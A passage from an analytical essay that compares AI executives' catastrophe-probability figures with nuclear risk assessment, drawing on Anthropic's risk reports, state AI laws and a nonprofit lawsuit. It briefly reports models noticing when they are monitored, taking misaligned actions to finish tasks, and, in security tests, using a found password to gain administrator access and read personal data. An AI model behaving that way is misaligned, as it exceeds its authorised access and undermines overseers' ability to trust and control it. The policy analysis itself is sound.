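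An established company might also exaggerate the danger to get strict safety rules. These rules cost large and small companies similar amounts in paperwork and testing, so they burden small companies more. Amodei already hoped for cooperation between AI developers when he was an employee, which counts against this motive as the origin of his views, but his company's interests could still influence which rules he supports now.

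Lennard focuses more on the effect of the leaders' warnings than on what the leaders believe. She notes that the September warnings coincided with growing opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms, and argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Her argument is a reason to discuss those harms instead, but it has no bearing on whether the 10% estimate is too high.

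Recruitment is a weaker motive. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a company that shares their concern, and Anthropic's founders describe the company as "a deeply values-driven organization" in a letter to prospective shareholders. But a company that hires worried people and keeps telling them the danger is grave risks losing them, as Coxon's resignation illustrates.

### Reasons to understate it

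Leaders also have reasons to understate their estimates or give none. Investors may not want to fund a product whose maker expects it to end in disaster. A chief executive who publicly estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe gives future plaintiffs evidence that he knew of the danger. Anthropic's filing lists Amodei's reputation as a business risk, according to Nolan.

Warnings also draw political criticism. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that before the listing, the US senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing". A leader whose company needs contracts, permits and goodwill from the government has reason to avoid such criticism. Amodei continued to warn despite it, which is some evidence that he is sincere, although a dispute with a senator also brings publicity.

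Coxon and Marks, both at Anthropic when they spoke, suggested that senior people are more afraid than they admit in public. Christiano's record fits this, since he gave percentages in 2023 but none in his warnings after joining OpenAI's board. Hinton gave a figure only after he left Google, which Alexander quotes as 10–50%. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both men might have changed what they said publicly for other reasons.

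Leaders probably differ in their incentives to overstate or understate the risk. Marketing and regulation give them reason to choose a figure high enough to impress people but low enough not to frighten them, and 10–25% fits that description fairly well. A leader who is honestly uncertain about an unprecedented event could also give a figure in that range, so readers can't tell from its size which explanation is correct. Leaders who give no figure avoid most of the drawbacks of a high one and most of the criticism that would follow a low one.

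### The panels' incentives

Panel members also face no penalty for a wrong forecast of catastrophe, since LEAP experts receive the same fee whatever they answer. Their answers differ from other claims made without penalty mainly because few members gain from what others believe.

Some of the prizes reward agreement instead of accuracy, as with the tournament's reciprocal scoring and LEAP's questions about how panellists will vote. They could pull outliers towards the median, but they give nobody a reason to push the median up or down.

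Reputation may have more influence. A superforecaster's standing rests on careful estimates, often for events that turn out not to happen, and a high probability of extinction might look naive to colleagues. A specialist in AI safety has the opposite incentive, because the job's importance depends on the danger being real. People can easily construct a motive for any estimate, so a motive counts for little without evidence that it changed someone's forecast.

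In one case, superforecasters gave a forecast that went against their own interests. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, would lose business if AI forecast as well as they do. Early in 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Even 2028 was too late or nearly so, since an AI model drew level with the superforecasters in July 2026.

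Good Judgment was more defensive. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it complained that the institute's summary had left out the panellists' reservations. Many had written that the test favours AI because it includes a lot of questions about weather, sport and finance, and because companies can enter many systems until one succeeds by luck. These reservations are reasonable, but the company had an obvious interest in emphasising them.

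Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, paid for LEAP together with the donor Craig Falls. The panel's overall median for 2100 is half the lowest figure Amodei has given, which suggests that the foundation's concern about AI risk did not shape the answers. As with AI Impacts' surveys, the funder is more likely to have influenced which questions researchers ask.

### What insiders know

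Company leaders know about things that panels can't see, including unreleased models, the results of internal safety tests and plans for the next training run. This could justify giving their figures extra weight. Todd found that the leaders forecast progress best, as one would expect if they had such an advantage.

LEAP offers a partial test, because some of its experts work in the AI industry. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists in every pairing. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), which they describe as similar to what chance would produce. Chance would produce about 20, so a small real difference is possible. Industry staff are also poor proxies for chief executives, and all the comparisons concerned AI progress, so they don't show whether insiders know more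 about the risk of catastrophe.

Anything leaders learn from unreleased models about how fast AI is progressing matters less if the panel's forecast already assumes rapid progress, such as AI finishing years of research in days. The leaders' advantage would then have to come from knowing how such systems behave and whether anyone can control them.

Insiders may know less about the risk of catastrophe than outsiders imagine. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said in its filing that it has difficulty judging the safety of its own models, which sometimes behave unexpectedly and can notice when people are monitoring them. A leader who reads the test results every week has better grounds than an outsider for believing that the tests are unreliable. That could justify a leader's higher estimate of the risk, but Anthropic has now published this information, so panellists can take it into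 account.

If private information were decisive, people with access to it should agree with each other more than they do. LeCun and Amodei had both seen their companies' models from the inside when they gave figures that differ more than a thousandfold. Alexander argues against the marketing charge by observing that people who never worked for an AI company are as alarmed as those who do. His observation also weakens the case for private information. The arguments that worry Amodei were available to him in 2013, when he had no company and no unreleased models to look at.

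## Whether leaders' remarks count as developer risk estimates

A developer risk estimate is a company's own documented figure for the harm its systems may cause, with a defined event, period and method. Four nonprofits that sued the leading AI companies in November 2026 treat the leaders' public warnings as something close to such an estimate. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disaster. Comparing the warnings with risk estimates from a field that relies on them, such as nuclear safety, can help in judging that claim.

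### Core damage frequency

Operators of American nuclear plants use probabilistic risk assessment, which means listing the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and calculating how often each should happen. One of the main results is the core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that a particular reactor will suffer serious damage to its fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how the agency uses this figure when an operator wants to change how it runs a plant.

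Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses its outside power supply once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It then depends on two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If these failures were independent, both generators would fail together 0.04% of the time. But a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, can stop both at once, and suppose that this adds another 0.06%. The chance of losing both generators is then 0.1%. If the staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, this sequence damages the core

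0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005

times per reactor-year, or once in 200,000 years. The analyst repeats the exercise for pipe breaks, fires, floods and earthquakes, and adds up the results. If the other sequences come to 0.00002, the reactor's core damage frequency is 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000 per year.

Suppose the operator wants to service both generators on the same day, which raises the chance of a shared fault from 0.06% to 0.1%. The frequency of this sequence rises from 0.000005 to 0.000007. The NRC sorts such requests by the size of the increase.

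| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without asking for the reactor's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The hypothetical increase is 2 in a million and the new total is 27 in a million, well below 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would consider the request but would not approve it on the numbers alone. The NRC describes the boundaries as indicative, and its staff also look at safety margins and backup systems before reaching a judgement. The operator has to show that its methods and data suit the decision.

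An operator must also deal with three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as the 2% failure rate. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as people's behaviour in an emergency. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the analysis omits, and the NRC admits that the size of this uncertainty is difficult or impossible to determine. For example, the NRC says analysts cannot yet explicitly model how a company's organisation affects safety.

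A nuclear plant's risk assessment has to describe the plant as it is, including earlier changes. According to the NRC's *RG 1.200*, certain licence holders must maintain and upgrade their assessments until the plant permanently stops operating.

### Scoring the two remarks

The nuclear example suggests seven features of a risk estimate: a defined event, a named system, a time period, a traceable method, stated uncertainty, someone accountable for the figure, and revision when the facts change. The table applies them to Amodei's 25% from September 2025, Hubinger's figure from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026).

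| Feature | Core damage frequency | Amodei's 25% | Hubinger's over 10% | Anthropic's August report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Yes: serious damage to the fuel | No: things go "really, really badly" | Yes: all humans die | Partly: catastrophic harm, by several routes |
| Named system | Yes: one reactor | No: AI in general | No: AI in general, mostly future systems | Yes: mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor |
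| Period | Yes: a year of operation | No | Yes: ten years | Partly: a coverage date |
| Traceable method | Yes: accident sequences | No | No | Partly: a written argument built on eight claims |
| Stated uncertainty | Yes: three kinds | No | Only a minimum | Partly: a list of limitations |
| Accountable party | Yes: the plant's operator | Partly: a chief executive, speaking on stage | No: an employee giving his own view | Yes: the company |
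| Revision | Yes | Repeated since, without reasons | No | Yes: successive reports |
| Form of the answer | Number | Number | Number | Words |

Amodei's figure fully meets none of the seven criteria. Axios' *Amodei on AI* defines the "(p)doom number" he was asked for as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but he answered about the probability of things going badly. Hubinger's figure meets two of the criteria. It can be compared with other forecasts but not audited, because readers have nothing they can check to learn why he said 10% rather than 3%.

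The missing method matters more than the missing event and period. Amodei could name the event and the period in one sentence if an interviewer asked, but a method would require someone to write down the routes to catastrophe and estimate the probability of each step.

### One figure for the whole industry

Both remarks concern AI from every developer, so neither describes the risk from Anthropic's models alone. A nuclear analyst can estimate the risk from each plant and add the results, but dividing a total risk among companies requires assumptions that neither man has supplied.

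Suppose that the 25% is correct and that five companies are equally responsible for it. If their risks are independent, each company has a 5.6% chance of causing the catastrophe, because 1 − (1 − 0.056)^5 is about 25%. Equal shares are arbitrary, and a regulator who divided the risk by computing power, sales or how advanced each company's models are would get different answers.

It is also doubtful that developers' risks are independent, since AI companies copy each other's methods and race each other. For example, two hypothetical developers might each be careful when working alone and have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. When they race, each cuts corners and has a 10% chance, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Closing either company would lower the total to 1%, removing 18 points of risk. Measured this way, the two companies' contributions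 add up to 36 points, nearly twice the total risk. Most of the risk in this example comes from the race, and assigning it to either company requires an extra rule about fairness.

A company's share of the risk could be negative. Amodei argues that Anthropic lowers the overall chance of collapse, and if he is right, that chance would be higher without Anthropic.

The choice of unit also affects how alarming a percentage sounds. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a nuclear reactor. That is true of a single reactor, but a hundred reactors, each running for ten years at a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year, would have a 9.5% chance of at least one damaged core. Hubinger's 10% is much worse because he was talking about the death of everyone, whereas a damaged core need not release much radiation. The NRC has a separate guideline, ten times stricter,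 for accidents that release a large amount early.

### What the companies put in writing

Anthropic has published several documents that look much more like risk estimates than its leaders' remarks do. These documents are about named models, and their conclusions are in words rather than numbers.

| Document | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Harmful actions by models in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" risk |
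| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The same danger from one model | "Very low but not negligible" risk |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Models that automate research | Very low risk |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low risk, up from very low |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Models that automate research | Low risk, with less confidence than before |
| Share prospectus, October 2026 | The technology the company sells | "Could pose" catastrophic or existential risks |

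*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether misaligned models might take actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger, one of its two internal reviewers, put the chance of human extinction above 10% less than a year later. The two positions are consistent, because the report was about existing models and his figure is mostly about future ones. It would therefore be a mistake to read his figure as Anthropic's rating of Claude, or the report's "very low" risk rating as Anthropic's view of where AI is heading.

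The ratings change with events. Webull carried a report that Anthropic raised its August rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after seeing models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic also became less sure of its rating for automated research because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements in the models. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic's report describes two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, including one that the company already uses heavily itself and that a risk estimate limited to released models would have missed.

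Words such as "low" leave a lot of room, however. Two of the August report's eight claims are that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if it exists. Together they set an upper limit on this route to catastrophe:

P(hidden misalignment that safeguards don't stop) = P(hidden misalignment) × P(safeguards fail given that)

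If "somewhat likely" means 60%, safeguards fail 40% of the time. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% gets a combined probability of 0.4%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, which would allow 4%. The real chance of catastrophe by this route should be lower than either figure, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic. But a tenfold difference in how readers interpret "very unlikely" could decide whether a regulator finds the risk tolerable.

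Outside reviewers at METR have tested some of this reasoning, using non-public material from Anthropic. They examined the February report's case that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low catastrophic risk through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and raised several significant objections to the report's analytical rigour. This finding concerns the argument, and the risk could still be very low.

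The review of August's misalignment section was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. They expect later reviews to be on different terms. Still, a nuclear plant operator can't veto the conclusions of NRC staff, and a reader who sees only the reviews that a company permits can't know whether it would have permitted a harsher one.

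Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to publishing these reports with some redactions and aims to have them independently reviewed. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can request outside reviews and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

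The share prospectus has the most serious legal consequences of any of these documents. Company officers and directors, including Amodei as chief executive, must sign the filing that contains it, and The State of AI describes its risk factors as legal representations of what management believes could go wrong. The warnings of catastrophe that Nolan and Mills quote from it use "could" and "may" and give no probability. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Nolan does quote an acknowledgement that the concern exists "within our organization", but it doesn't identify who holds the concern or how strongly.

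The filing is more concrete about events that have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. A risk analyst could do more with a count of such incidents than with statements about what AI might do.

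Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This describes the possible size of the harm without estimating its likelihood. Insurers' prices would provide an outside estimate of that likelihood, but there is no market for covering the worst cases. If there were, a premium of $2 million a year for $1 billion of cover, for example, would suggest that the insurer thought the annual chance of a full payout was below 0.2%, since it would otherwise expect to lose money.

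OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have written safety frameworks that rely on thresholds for what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the thresholds are called critical capability levels. A finding that a model has reached a threshold triggers safeguards, but it isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Similarly, a rule requiring stronger containment buildings for reactors above a certain power is useful, but it doesn't show how often a reactor will fail.

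### What the law requires

According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy*, Anthropic sees California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring transparency and structured risk evaluation. As adopted in 2025, none of them requires developers to give a numerical probability of catastrophe.

The European code comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can express the result as a number, a position on a chart or a word such as "moderate". Anthropic's "low" is therefore the kind of answer the code allows.

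SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms a forecaster could use, as the risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing that risk and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both laws specify what developers must disclose about their process but let them decide how to state their conclusions.

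California's law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Amodei's 25% is probably outside this provision because it concerns AI as a whole. The provision could matter more if a company rated its own models' risk "very low" while its executives privately believed the risk from those models was high. Coxon's allegation of private fear is less specific than that.

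### The nonprofits' lawsuit

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones (EconoTimes, 2026, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*).

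The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself). By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote the leaders of four of the companies and, for Google, a Google DeepMind paper, but the quotations vary widely in age and precision. In the plaintiffs' company-by-company passage, only Amodei's quotation includes a percentage, 25%. They report his words accurately, then add that he says the threat includes a large biological attack, which comes from a July 2023 news story published two years before he gave the 25% figure. Their main quotation from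 Altman, that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", is from 2015, and Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" is from 2014. Read literally, Altman's sentence implies a probability above 50%, which is hard to reconcile with his recent and much vaguer "big enough to take seriously".

A lawsuit can use remarks like these without treating them as measurements. If a company's leader says in public that the technology may be catastrophic, the company can't easily claim that nobody there had thought of it, and it makes little difference whether the leader said 25% or 5%. But the plaintiffs' further claim that the odds are intolerably high depends on the size of the number, what it refers to, and how much of the risk the defendants cause. Their request concerns the companies' future models, which is also where Hubinger sees the danger, so his remark fits their case better than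 the companies' ratings of existing models do.

### The case for counting the remarks

A chief executive speaks for the company in a way that few others can. California's rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a person's statement against a company if the company authorised that person to speak about the subject, and Amodei regularly discusses AI risk as head of Anthropic. The case for attributing Hubinger's remarks to the company is weaker, because he was giving his own view on social media. Both men have seen unreleased models and internal test results, though this may not make their estimates more accurate.

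Leaders' remarks can't be ruled out as risk estimates just because they are opinions, since nuclear risk assessments also contain subjective judgements. The NRC accepts that the probability distributions for inputs such as failure rates can express an analyst's degree of belief, and that the weights given to rival models are subjective. In a reactor assessment, though, each judgement belongs to a particular step, so another engineer can replace one and see how much the total changes.

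Perhaps the best reason to count the remarks is that the companies have offered no better number for the same danger. Anthropic's reports rate existing models, but its leaders worry mainly about future ones. A policymaker who ignored Amodei's and Hubinger's figures because they lack a method would be left with the phrase "could pose", which is even less informative.

### The case against

Counting a leader's remark as the company's estimate would first require choosing which leader to count. At Anthropic, Mann gave 0–10%, Amodei gives 10–25% and Hubinger gives more than 10%, each for a different outcome. Giving an interview doesn't settle such differences, and a company can have a single estimate only if somebody has the job of settling them.

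Treating the remarks as official would also penalise leaders for being candid. Amodei would face lawsuits and regulators over a reply to a journalist, while Altman and Hassabis, who have avoided giving numbers, would not. Other executives would learn to keep quiet, and the public would know less about what the people building AI believe, even if the rule was meant to make companies more open.

Another objection is that it is too early for numerical estimates of AI risk, official or not. The nuclear industry's history gives this objection some support. In 1975, a study for the NRC led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the probabilities of severe accidents at American reactors. A 1978 review concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Reactor engineers at least had failure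 rates for pumps and valves, while AI developers have no comparable data on how often a highly capable system turns against its makers. People might therefore trust a figure produced by a formal method more than they should.

Rasmussen's study was still useful, although its total was unreliable. By working through accident sequences, it had found that small leaks and human error contributed a large part of the risk, and in March 1979 a small leak and a series of human errors partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island. A developer that had to break its estimate into steps might also identify the main sources of risk, even if its final number was unreliable.

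### A remark as grounds for asking

A middle view is that a leader's remark gives a regulator good reason to demand a risk estimate but isn't one itself. If the head of an airline said there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, an aviation authority would ask what he meant, which aircraft he had in mind, and to see his calculations, rather than record the risk as 25%.

Demanding estimates only from companies whose leaders had made such remarks would again punish candour, since companies with silent executives would escape. It would be fairer to ask every developer above a certain size. The leaders' warnings would then justify the rule without singling anyone out. The regulator could use the event that California has already defined, ask for its probability over the next year for each company's own models, including those used only internally, and require a senior officer to sign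 the answer. A wide range, such as 0.01% to 2%, would be acceptable if the company explained why the two ends differed.

An independent panel could check several parts of such an estimate, starting by forecasting the same event. The LEAP panel's question about a major harm event would need rewording first, because it covers AI from all developers and sets a damage threshold of $100 billion, compared with California's $1 billion. A company whose figure was a hundred times lower than the panel's would have to explain what it knew that the panel didn't.

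The panel could also test the steps against minor incidents, which happen often enough to count. Suppose a developer expects its models to break into an outside system 0.5 times a year and thinks 1% of such break-ins would lead to a disaster. Its estimate for this route is then 0.5% a year. If four unrelated break-ins happened in one year, the chance of seeing that many or more at the developer's expected rate would have been only about 0.2%. The panel could conclude, without waiting for a disaster, that the expected rate was almost certainly too low. The 1% would be harder to test, because it depends on how the worst cases differ from the ordinary ones.

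To do this, the panel would need access to internal incident records and the right to publish its findings without the company's permission, which the reviewers of Anthropic's August report did not have. It would also need to accept some redactions, because a detailed account of how a model could cause mass deaths might help someone cause them.

Hubinger's 10% would remain the hardest to check, since it depends on systems that nobody has built. An engineer can assess a reactor from its drawings, but AI developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A regulator could still ask for estimates before and after each large training run. The first would be mostly judgement, but if a developer's models were repeatedly more capable or harder to control than it had predicted, the panel would have a documented reason to distrust that developer's next forecast.
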